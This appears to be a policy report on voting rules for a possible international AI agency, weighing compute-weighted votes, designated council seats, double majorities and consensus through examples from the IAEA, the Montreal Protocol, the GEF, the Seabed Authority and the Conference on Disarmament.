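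Few states would build data centres just to win votes. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so 1.8 per cent would be about 308,000. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, a state with a 1.8 per cent share would have to spend nearly $10 billion on chips alone to double it.

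The effect on a state that already has the chips is more worrying, because the formula would discourage it from cutting capacity. If the United States closed a third of its capacity and nobody else did, it would have 48 of the remaining 76 units, or 63 per cent, and could no longer pass a two-thirds decision alone. A member that agreed to limits would lose votes on top of the expense of the cuts, while one that broke them would gain votes if its new chips counted.

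A cap works better than one might expect. If the treaty limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, as Intelsat's did, and divided the rest by computing power, China would have 21.4 per cent and each smaller state 3.9 per cent. The United States could then close almost three quarters of its computing capacity, from 72 units to about 19, without losing votes. However, members below the cap would still gain votes by building more capacity, and the cap alone would more than double China's share.

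A frozen baseline, which counts compute as it stood on a past date and ignores later changes, would remove every member's incentive to build up compute for votes. The date has to be in the past because announcing a future one would encourage members to stock up first. The baseline would soon be out of date. The total performance of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If total capacity grew at that rate for three years, the chips in the baseline would make up only about 6 per cent of it. National shares change more slowly than totals, so a baseline might remain tolerable for a few years, but a country that started building later could reasonably object.

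The agency could instead count only the compute that members place under inspection, which would reward openness. If China and the other ten put all of their compute under inspection and the United States put in half, the American share would fall from 72 to 56 per cent and China's would rise from 10 to 16. This rule fits well with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The agency would then have a register of chips for its ordinary work and could also use it to calculate votes.

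But a member could still get more votes by building more inspected data centres. The agency could prevent this by combining the two remedies, multiplying each member's frozen share by the fraction of its present compute under inspection. A member with a frozen share of 10 units would have 10 if it opened all its compute to inspection and 5 if it opened half. This seems the most promising version, although it depends on a good estimate of the compute each member has not declared. It would also do little to restrain a state that cared more about secrecy than about its votes.

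### Counting capacity once

Some treaties avoid most of these incentives by counting capacity only to decide when they enter into force. This happens once enough states have joined and together account for enough of the activity that the treaty regulates.

| Treaty | States needed | Capacity needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballast Water Management Convention (2004) | 30 | 35% of merchant shipping tonnage | 2017 |
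| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | 11 | Two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2016 |

These clauses protect early members from taking on costs while the largest producers stay outside. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both used a year before the treaty was signed, so no state could raise its weight by producing more. (The Montreal Protocol later used a different rule for votes among its members.)

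The Kyoto Protocol shows how such a clause can create an accidental veto. The United States, which produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted, refused to ratify, so the treaty could take effect only if Russia, with about 17 per cent, joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

Compute is even more concentrated than emissions were. At current shares, an AI treaty that required members to have more than 28 per cent of the world's compute could not take effect without the United States. The threshold would have to be above 90 per cent to make China's membership necessary as well. At 95 per cent, any three of the ten smaller states in the example could also keep the treaty from taking effect. Naming the United States and China in the clause would be simpler, but it would give each of them an explicit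 veto over whether the agency began.

### Weights in AI proposals

Few proposals for an international AI body specify how many votes each country would have. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill adapts the Intelsat model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project would also act as a regulator by requiring members to get its approval for any training run outside the project that exceeds 10²⁷ computing operations. MacAskill offers the details as a starting point for criticism and expects many of them to be wrong.

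Votes would depend on each country's equity, meaning its investment in the project, not its compute. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that refrained from unauthorised frontier training, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to countries and companies, but companies would get no votes.

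The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without other members if all nine agreed. China would not be a founder, and even if it bought all the equity on sale, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes and could not block a major decision alone.

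If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were not counted in votes, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the need for the other founders' separate consent would restrain it. As further safeguards, MacAskill proposes placing half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

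MacAskill justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility, since the United States or its companies would otherwise probably build AGI without foreign oversight. That may be enough for close allies to accept the majority, but it gives China very little reason to stop its own frontier work. The plan relies on excluding from AI trade any countries that refuse.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join later. A state's capacity would then help it win a seat rather than extra votes.

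## How does the IAEA reserve board seats for technologically advanced states?

The IAEA has reserved seats on its Board of Governors for the leading nuclear states since 1957. This guarantees them a part in the Board's decisions, but they can be outvoted because they have no veto and each of the Board's 35 members has one vote.

### Two routes onto the Board

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, divides the Board into 13 designated seats and 22 elected ones. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing materials such as uranium. If any of the Statute's eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board also designates that region's most advanced state, which at present adds three members. The General Conference, the IAEA's plenary, elects the other 22 members for two years, mostly by regional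 quota. Unlike designated members, they cannot serve two terms in a row.

The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* set two kinds of majority. Only yes and no votes count toward either, and a proposal fails if the vote is tied.

| Decision | Majority | Yes votes needed if all 35 vote | Yes votes needed if only a quorum of 24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matters, including a finding that a state has broken its obligations | More than half | 18 | 13 |
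| The budget, the choice of director-general, changes to the Board's own rules | Two thirds | 24 | 16 |

The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, that another type of question requires a two-thirds majority. A majority that feared losing control could use this power to make later decisions harder to pass.

### The bargain of 1956

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a study based on the IAEA's archives, describes the Board's composition as one of the most disputed parts of the Statute. In 1955, the United States circulated a draft that reserved 10 of 16 seats for the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

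Twelve states negotiated a new draft of the IAEA's statute in Washington in early 1956. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a leading source of uranium, replied that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The twelve agreed on 23 seats. Five went to the most advanced states worldwide, five to regional leaders, two to other producers, one to a supplier of technical assistance, and ten to elected members.

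India had also proposed a list of eight regions close to the final one, and it took the designated seat for South Asia. Brazil and South Africa got the seats for their own regions. The regional seats gave some countries outside the small group of nuclear leaders a stake in the system, which probably made the bargain easier to accept.

When 86 states met to adopt the Statute that autumn, the negotiators opposed nearly every change to their "delicate balance." The Philippines proposed replacing the three seats for producers and suppliers with elected ones, but did not press for a vote because it wanted the agency to be established. Two proposals to guarantee more seats for Africa and the Middle East failed.

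### More seats, but no demotions

Members have enlarged the Board three times since then and agreed on a fourth enlargement that has not taken effect.

| Change | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Board, 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| In force 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| In force 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Seat for China, agreed 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
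| Agreed 1999, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

Some negotiators said they had informally agreed in 1956 that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats on the Board, but in 1957 the General Conference elected only Egypt from that area. In 1961 the Conference approved an amendment guaranteeing the area three elected seats, but failed to elect an African candidate at the same session. The Board could offer Ghana and Tunisia only non-voting places until the amendment took effect in 1963.

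For the 1973 enlargement, the General Conference adopted a Western-backed text over a Soviet-backed plan for a smaller Board, by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The adopted text abolished the seats for producers and technical assistance, and raised the number of seats for global leaders from five to nine. Designated members lost their majority on the Board but kept enough votes to block a two-thirds decision if they all opposed it. Belgium argued in 1985 that no revision could succeed unless it preserved such a "blocking third".

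China got its seat comparatively easily. In 1984 the Board recommended a tenth place for global leaders "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to Mayhew. China took a designated seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until about five years later. By adding a place, members avoided deciding which existing leader was less advanced than China. By then, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had been asking for five more elected seats for seven years, and they waited another 15 for the 1999 amendment.

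### The stalled amendment and states without a region

The 1999 amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the IAEA's members. Sixty-eight states had accepted it by 2025, but membership growth had raised the number required from 96 in 2007 to 120. Only eight states accepted it between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about 50 years, even if no more states joined the IAEA.

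The amendment also cannot take effect until the Board adopts, and the General Conference confirms, a list that places every member in a region. Each body must approve the list by 90 per cent of the yes and no votes, so four governors could block it if all 35 voted. The dispute over the list is partly about Israel, which Arab states did not want in the Middle East and South Asia group before a regional peace.

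Without such a list, existing groups decide whom to admit, and a state in no group cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan, a major uranium exporter, tried to join one for three decades. Groups have a reason to refuse, because each new member increases competition for their seats (Davenport, 2023, *States Pass Resolution to Reform IAEA Board*). Seventeen states had no group in 2023. That year the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to ask members to accept the amendment and groups to be flexible. China, Russia and the United States voted in favour, but the resolution did not place any state in a group.

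In 2025 Kazakhstan announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East group's seat, and after hurried negotiations the group agreed to admit it. Twelve states still have no group, but most of them have not accepted the amendment meant to help them. An AI agency could avoid leaving states without a group by assigning every state to a region in its treaty and requiring the plenary to assign each new member to one when it joins.

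### Outvoting Russia and China

Board votes on Iran's nuclear programme show what the system can do when its leading members disagree. The table lists seven of the main votes since 2005.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | Report to the UN Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
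| June 2020 | Call for access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | China, Russia |
| June 2022 | Criticism over unexplained uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| June 2026 | Demand for access and an account of enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| September 2026 | Report to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

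The June 2026 figures come from ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) and the September ones from ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China supported the 2006 referral but opposed all five later resolutions in the table. If either had held a veto, none of those five would have passed.

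The Board leaves abstentions out of the count, and this mattered nearly as much as the absence of a veto. Every resolution in the table won well over two thirds of the yes and no votes. If the Statute had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, four of the seven would have failed, including both findings of non-compliance. The latest referral would have fallen one vote short. Governments that did not want to side openly with either Washington or Moscow could abstain without blocking the decision.

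The plenary can vote against American wishes. Six days after the September vote, Iran's mission in Vienna announced that the General Conference had elected Iran to its steering committee despite American efforts to prevent it, according to *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

Winning a vote has not given inspectors access. Iran still keeps them out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and offers new inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can also veto any Security Council sanctions.

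For an AI agency, a vote about a leading member would be a more relevant test than a vote about Iran. On 3 March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2, with five abstentions, to urge Russia to stop its actions at nuclear sites in Ukraine. The next day, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. The Board could condemn Russia, a designated member, over its objection but could not make it comply.

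### Who would judge which states lead in AI?

Under the IAEA's model, the outgoing council of an AI agency would decide which states were "most advanced". The IAEA has never agreed on a formula for this. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of dividing seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of nuclear materials and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group in the 1990s found fair support for a set of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them.

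The Board's judgement can therefore be openly political. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the leading African state, although apartheid South Africa had a much larger nuclear industry. Many people would defend that decision, but it was not based on technical rank.

A council would have even more room to argue about which states are most advanced in AI. The United States and China would probably qualify under any measure, but the order below them would depend on the measure chosen, as with weighted votes. Counting models, for example, might favour France or Canada. Developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so a ranking based on public models could be wrong. The agency could adopt Egypt's old demand for proof and require any state seeking a designated seat to let the secretariat check its compute and test its developers' best models. The secretariat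 would then publish a ranking, and the council could depart from it only by a two-thirds vote.

Rewarding capacity with a seat would distort incentives less than rewarding it with votes. The United States could hold only one seat, so it would gain no extra representation by building another data centre. Only states near the cut-off for a seat would have a reason to build more or to exaggerate their capacity.

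States ranked near the cutoff could also swap places every year. To prevent this, a treaty that reserved six seats for global leaders could let a member keep its seat until it ranked below eighth in two consecutive annual reviews. Some states would then wait for a seat despite ranking in the top six, but the council's membership would be more stable. The IAEA has mostly handled new leaders by adding seats, and an AI agency that did this every few years would soon have a very large council.

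Who decides which states qualify for reserved seats matters as much as the criterion they use. The International Civil Aviation Organization reserves council seats for states of chief importance in air transport, and the International Maritime Organization reserves them for the main providers of shipping services. In both, the plenary elects the members of each category. After invading Ukraine, Russia lost its seat on the aviation council in 2022 and on the maritime council in 2023, but it kept its designated seat at the IAEA. The United States and China would presumably prefer the IAEA's method, or a treaty that named them outright.

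### A sample council of 27

The following council adapts the IAEA's design, with fewer seats and six larger regions. The named states are examples, not a ranking.

| Route | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced worldwide | 6 | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea |
| Most advanced in each remaining region | 4 | Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa |
| Elected from Africa | 5 | Rotating |
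| Elected from Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Rotating |
| Elected from the Middle East and South Asia | 3 | Rotating |
| Elected from East Asia and the Pacific | 3 | Rotating |
| Elected from Western Europe and North America | 2 | Rotating |
| Elected from Eastern Europe | 1 | Rotating |

Some of the regional seats would be contentious. The United Arab Emirates might claim India's, and Poland might claim Russia's.

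If all 27 members vote, a simple majority takes 14 votes and a two-thirds majority 18, so ten members can block a two-thirds decision.

| Group | Votes | Under a simple majority | Under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | Need 12 others to pass a proposal | Need eight others to block one |
| United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the two elected Western members | 7 | Need seven others to pass | Need three others to block |
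| All designated members | 10 | Need four others to pass | Can block |
| All members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia | 14 | Can pass | Can block |
| All elected members | 17 | Can pass | Can block, but need one designated member to pass |

Each state would have 3.7 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index. If members voted at random, a proposal would pass half the time under a simple majority and 6 per cent of the time under a two-thirds rule.

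These equal shares do not account for alliances. Suppose that the seven American-aligned members always vote together, China and Russia always oppose them, and the other 18 members vote at random. Under a simple majority, a proposal backed by the American side passes 88 per cent of the time, and one backed by China and Russia passes 12 per cent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, the figures are 24 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent. China could probably win over many of the 18, especially on access to technology, but it would need 12 of them for an ordinary decision, while the United States would need seven.

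In this example, the outgoing council could replace Russia with Poland by an ordinary vote, leaving China without a reliable partner among the designated members. China would therefore have good reason to study the list of designated allies before agreeing to this council. The United States might worry more about the 14 members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, which could pass a decision against both AI powers.

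### Do designated seats entrench the leaders?

The IAEA's record offers considerable support to critics of designated seats. All ten states that held seats as global or regional leaders in 1957 were on the Board again in 2025–26, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, although South Africa lost its seat for part of that time. Over the same period, the share of members with a seat fell from 23 of 60 to 35 of about 180. Iran has complained since 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of states with advanced nuclear technology.

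Iran has an obvious interest in weakening the Board, which keeps voting against it. It had earlier proposed enlarging the Board and transferring many of the Board's powers to the General Conference. The National's *Under renewed IAEA pressure, Iran seeks to blunt UN nuke agency's powers* predicted that the plan would fail because the Board would not agree to weaken itself. The Board's opposition is only part of the difficulty, since the Board can submit observations on an amendment but cannot veto one, and the 13 designated states are far too few to prevent two thirds of the members from accepting it. The 1999 amendment has stalled largely because more than 100 governments, many of which might gain from it, have not completed their acceptance.

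Defenders can answer that designation has kept rival powers in one organisation without giving any of them a veto. The Soviet Union stayed after losing the vote on the 1973 enlargement, and Russia and China have stayed despite repeatedly losing votes on Iran. The United States suspended its participation for several months in 1982–83, but in response to the General Conference's rejection of Israel's credentials, not a Board decision. This is some evidence that great powers will tolerate losing votes in a council where they always have a seat.

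But the Board has asked little of them at home. The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, accept IAEA inspections of civilian sites voluntarily, and the Board cannot order them to reduce their arsenals. Most IAEA inspections check that other countries are not building nuclear weapons, a goal all five generally share. An AI council would have to decide what the United States and China could do in their own data centres. Designated seats alone would probably not keep the two countries in an agency that could halt their developers' work by a simple majority vote.

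An AI treaty could at least limit the entrenchment from the start. In 1982 Spain proposed a formula that would have enlarged the IAEA's Board automatically as the organisation grew. An AI agency could apply such a formula only to elected seats, for example by adding one for every ten new members. The leading states would keep their seats, but their share of the votes would fall as others joined, without an amendment that could take decades to ratify.

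## Can a rule requiring two majorities protect both AI powers and other states?

Designated seats guarantee leading states a part in decisions but do not stop other members from outvoting them. A double majority offers more protection, because a proposal passes only if it wins two majorities. In one form, the members vote once and the organisation counts the votes twice, once by number of states and once by a weight such as population or money. In the other, the treaty sorts the members into groups, and each group must agree.

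In the EU's Council of Ministers, as Forethought explains, a law proposed by the European Commission usually needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law on the population test takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it alone. Bodies that regulate trade in a commodity often count votes by group instead, with exporters in one group and importers in the other.

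### Two groups in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol requires states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for this. The fund's Executive Committee has 14 members, seven from a group of developing countries and seven from the other parties, and each group chooses its own members. Under the committee's terms of reference, *Annex X* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members must first seek consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each group. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, this ensures that neither donors nor recipients dominate the fund.

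If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes in total and at least four from each group.

| Yes votes, developing countries | Yes votes, other parties | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it is short of two thirds |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because one group lacks a majority |

The requirement for a majority in each group changes the result only when one group votes 7–0 in favour and the other votes 4–3 against. If members voted at random, a proposal would pass 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent under a two-thirds rule alone. Most of the protection comes from the equal division of seats, since neither group can reach ten votes without three from the other.

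The protocol's plenary uses the same voting formula to tighten the phase-out of chemicals the protocol already covers. These adjustments bind every party, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The group majorities matter far more in these votes, because about three quarters of the 198 parties belong to the developing group and could reach two thirds without a single industrialised country.

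In the original 1987 protocol, the second test required the states voting for a tighter schedule to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The 1990 London amendment, published by UNEP, replaced this test with the requirement for a majority in each of the two groups.

Two reasons for the change seem likely. First, industrialised countries used most of the chemicals in the 1980s, so the consumption test protected them but not developing countries. Second, the parties badly wanted China and India to join, since both had stayed out and could have built large industries using the chemicals. The London meeting offered developing countries both the fund and a group vote, and China and India joined within two years.

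Consumption was also a poor long-term measure because the treaty was meant to eliminate it. Industrialised countries had to make their cuts about ten years before developing ones, so they would have lost blocking power by complying. States that cut their compute would lose blocking power in the same way if votes were weighted by compute.

The 1987 protocol also required a double majority to stop a cut to half of 1986 levels, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990). The cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, with at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so a deadlock would have left it in place. An AI treaty could include a compute limit that took effect on a set date unless two majorities voted to suspend it. The United States and China could then each block a suspension, but both would first have to accept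 the limit in the treaty.

### Countries and contributions at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, counts the same members twice in a vote. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank and used the Bank's weighted votes. Developing countries called for more democratic decisions, and governments restructured it in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025).

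Under the facility's founding text, reproduced in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the 32-member Council decides by consensus. If consensus seems unattainable, any Council member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs the support of both 60 per cent of all participating countries and countries that have made 60 per cent of total contributions. With 186 participants, it needs 112 countries, so 75 can block it by voting no or not voting. Donors that made more than 40 per cent of contributions can also block it.

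Most Council members represent several countries and, unlike IMF directors, may cast each country's vote separately. Contributions count cumulatively from the start of the facility, so a donor that stops paying keeps the weight it has earned, although its share shrinks as others pay more.

The GEF Council had never held a formal vote when Pérez del Castillo interviewed 31 of its 32 members for *Governance of the GEF* (2009). It still decided by consensus in 2017, according to the *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018) by the facility's evaluation office (GEF IEO). The evaluators also found a high level of trust among Council members.

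Consensus in the GEF Council no longer requires every member to agree. In June 2026 the United States opposed three of 16 projects, in Sudan, Eritrea and Zimbabwe, and declined to join the consensus on four others, citing its "America First foreign policy". These seven projects accounted for about half of the funding for all 16. The Council approved them all, and the American objections appear in footnotes to its record, with no mention of a vote (GEF, 2026). The United States could have demanded a vote, but to block a project it would have needed enough allies to pass one of the two 40 per cent thresholds.

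The Council's record is therefore weak evidence of how often a double majority fails in practice, but better evidence that members will avoid using the rule when they can protect themselves in other ways. Donors negotiate their contributions every four years, and 74 per cent of those Pérez del Castillo interviewed thought that these negotiations largely shaped the Council's priorities. He also concluded that the weight of contributions influenced decisions even though nobody voted.

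### Four chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority divides its 36-member Council into more than two groups. According to Forethought, four seats go to large consumers of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in deep-sea mining, and four to large exporters of those minerals. Each of these groups is a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. Most important decisions need two thirds of the members voting and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. (Mining plans that the Authority's technical commission has recommended follow a different rule.)

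Three states in a chamber of four can thus block a decision that the other 33 members support. The 1994 agreement offered the United States a seat in the consumers' chamber, where it could have blocked a decision only with the support of two of the other three members.

The Clinton administration found this acceptable and signed the agreement in 1994. The full US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, has never voted on it. Opponents have objected to the Authority's voting rules, to its power over American mining companies, and to paying royalties to an international body. Voting by chambers may have satisfied the negotiators, but it did not overcome the objection to having an international regulator at all. An AI agency would probably face the same objection in Washington.

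### Two majorities in the council of five

In the earlier council of five, A has 40 votes, B 25, C 15, and D and E 10 each. Suppose A (the United States) and B (China) form one group, the other three form a second, and a proposal needs a majority of the members in each group. The first group has only two members, so both must agree, along with at least two of the other three.

Only four of the 32 possible coalitions can win (ABCD, ABCE, ABDE and all five members together), so the power to act is 0.125. The same four coalitions win when a decision needs 85 of the 100 weighted votes, so the two rules are equivalent in this council. The next table compares the group rule with two alternatives.

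| Rule | Winning coalitions | Power to act | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and two of the other three | 4 | 0.125 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| At least one of A and B, and two of the other three | 12 | 0.375 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Three of the five members, with 60 of the 100 votes | 12 | 0.375 | 38.5% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The first rule protects both groups. A and B can impose a decision on the other states only if two of those states agree, and the others cannot impose one on A or B. But it leads to the same frequent deadlock as the 85-vote rule.

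The second rule removes the individual vetoes and triples the power to act, but A could join two small states to bind B. China would have little reason to accept this while more of the small states were American allies. The third rule, modelled on the GEF's, gives B no more power than D or E, despite B's 25 votes. A has no veto either, because the other four members have exactly the 60 votes needed. If one vote moved from any other member to A, A would have a veto.

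A group rule is less sensitive to such small changes than weighted voting is. If one vote moved from A to C, the 85-vote rule would give C a veto, since the other four members would have only 84 votes. Nothing would change under the group rule. This is an advantage when the weights depend on quantities as uncertain and fast-changing as compute, provided that the members can agree on the groups.

### Which states would count as AI powers?

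Agreeing on the groups would be difficult because each AI power's protection depends on which other states are in its group. If the group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto. If the EU joined as a single member, any two of the three could form a majority, so neither country would have a veto. If the group consisted of the six leading states in the earlier council of 27, a majority would be four. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea would have five of the six votes, so China could not block anything they agreed on.

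The treaty could, for example, place every state that hosts more than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first group. The United States and China would qualify at present. All other countries together host about 18 per cent, so at most three of them could qualify. A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates might pass that threshold by hosting data centres for American companies. If it then voted with the United States, China would lose its veto.

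The EU could argue that it should qualify as an AI power on the combined capacity of its members, or that its member states should vote separately among the importers, where they would have 27 votes. India might prefer to lead the larger group, since it has more in common with countries that want access to AI than with the two leaders, but its vote would be more likely to be decisive in the smaller group. Middle powers would probably choose whichever group gave them more influence, whether or not it matched their role in AI.

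Existing organisations offer several ways to sort members, none of them ideal for AI:

- The Montreal Protocol's developing group took in developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. China, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are still in it, so the classification has outlasted large changes in their economies.
- At the GEF, a country that wants to change constituency needs the agreement of the countries in the new one and then the Council's confirmation, according to the rules of procedure published by the GEF (2024). An AI agency that copied this would let existing members keep a newcomer out, as the IAEA's regional groups did with Kazakhstan.
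- The Seabed Authority lists the states that qualify for each group before it elects its Council. A state that qualifies for more than one can represent only one of them.

The Seabed Authority's method seems the best starting point. The secretariat of an AI agency could publish capacity figures every four years and move states between groups by a fixed formula. If moving a state required a double majority instead, either group could block the move, and the original classification might last for decades. But the formula would be less safe for China, which could lose its veto when a third state qualified. China would probably insist that the treaty name the two AI powers and give each a veto.

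Voting in groups would also protect other states only collectively. A single importer such as Barbados could not stop a decision that most importers supported, and either AI power could pressure enough importers to win a majority of their group, much as the United States did in the shipping vote.

### Why funds find the rule easier

A fund can settle many disagreements by adjusting a grant, delaying a project or approving a package that contains something for each side. In June 2026, for instance, the GEF Council asked to see the final documents for six of the 16 projects before its chief executive endorsed them. The six included the projects in Sudan and Eritrea that the United States opposed. An order to halt a training run is much harder to compromise on, and a delay of several weeks could defeat its purpose.

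Outvoted members also have less at stake in a fund than in an AI agency. An outvoted donor helps pay for a project it dislikes, and an outvoted recipient misses a grant. Both expect to return for the next round, and each group needs the other, since donors want results that only recipients can deliver. If a funding vote fails, the money goes unspent, whereas a failed vote to halt dangerous AI work could let that work continue.

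Coercive bodies must also decide whether the accused can vote. If the group contained only the two AI powers and the United States lost its vote while under investigation, China would cast the group's only vote on its rival. Each country would have good reason to refuse that arrangement. But if the accused kept its vote, the agency could never find against either AI power without that country's consent.

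The EU and the Montreal Protocol are partial exceptions, because both use double majorities for decisions that bind states. But the EU has courts to enforce its laws and still requires unanimity on security and tax, as Forethought notes. Industry developed substitutes for most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, so countries could meet a tighter phase-out schedule without giving up refrigeration. Frontier AI has no similar substitute, and a country that stopped developing it might expect its rival to pull ahead.

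These differences suggest using a double majority for some decisions but not others. It could work well for an AI agency's budget, for help with testing in poorer countries, and for lifting limits that the treaty had already put in force. A halt would already need the consent of both AI powers, and a double majority would add a second requirement without making that consent easier to get.

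## What has the consensus rule done to disarmament talks?

A double majority can give each AI power a veto, while consensus gives every member something close to one. Disarmament talks have used consensus for decades. Their record is the nearest test of how the rule would work in an AI agency, partly because one set of talks concerns weapons that use AI.

### No treaty since 1996

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, is the main standing body for negotiating global arms treaties. Every state known to have nuclear weapons belongs to it. The Conference and its predecessors produced the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but it has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

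The Conference needs consensus for every decision, even its programme of work, which sets out what members will negotiate that year. A mandate to negotiate lapses when the annual session ends. A state that fears a treaty can therefore block talks before they start, and do so again the next year.

Members agreed in 1998 and again in 2009 to negotiate a ban on producing the fissile material used in nuclear weapons. Each attempt failed within the year. After the 1998 agreement, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2009 Pakistan accepted the programme of work and then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. It objects that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks.

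Consensus is harder to reach in a larger body. If each of n members independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none objects is 0.98ⁿ.

| Members | Example | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The small council used earlier | 90% |
| 38 | Conference on Disarmament, early 1996 | 46% |
| 65 | Conference on Disarmament, today | 27% |
| 128 | Parties to the convention that covers autonomous weapons | 8% |
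| 193 | All UN members | 2% |

Under a two-thirds rule, proposals this popular would practically always pass. With a 27 per cent chance of agreement, the Conference would still have agreed on a programme about one year in four. The real record is worse because objections are not random; Pakistan has much the same reason to object every year.

### How the test ban got past India

Supporters of the test ban saved it by moving the text to a body that votes.

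1. A committee of the Conference negotiated from January 1994. By August 1996 it had a text that all five recognised nuclear powers could accept.
2. India objected that the text set no deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons. It also objected to the clause that made India one of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty needs.
3. On 20 August India blocked the Conference from adopting the text or sending it to the UN General Assembly.
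4. Belgium submitted the text to the Conference as a document of its own, which needed nobody's consent.
5. Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the identical text.
6. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

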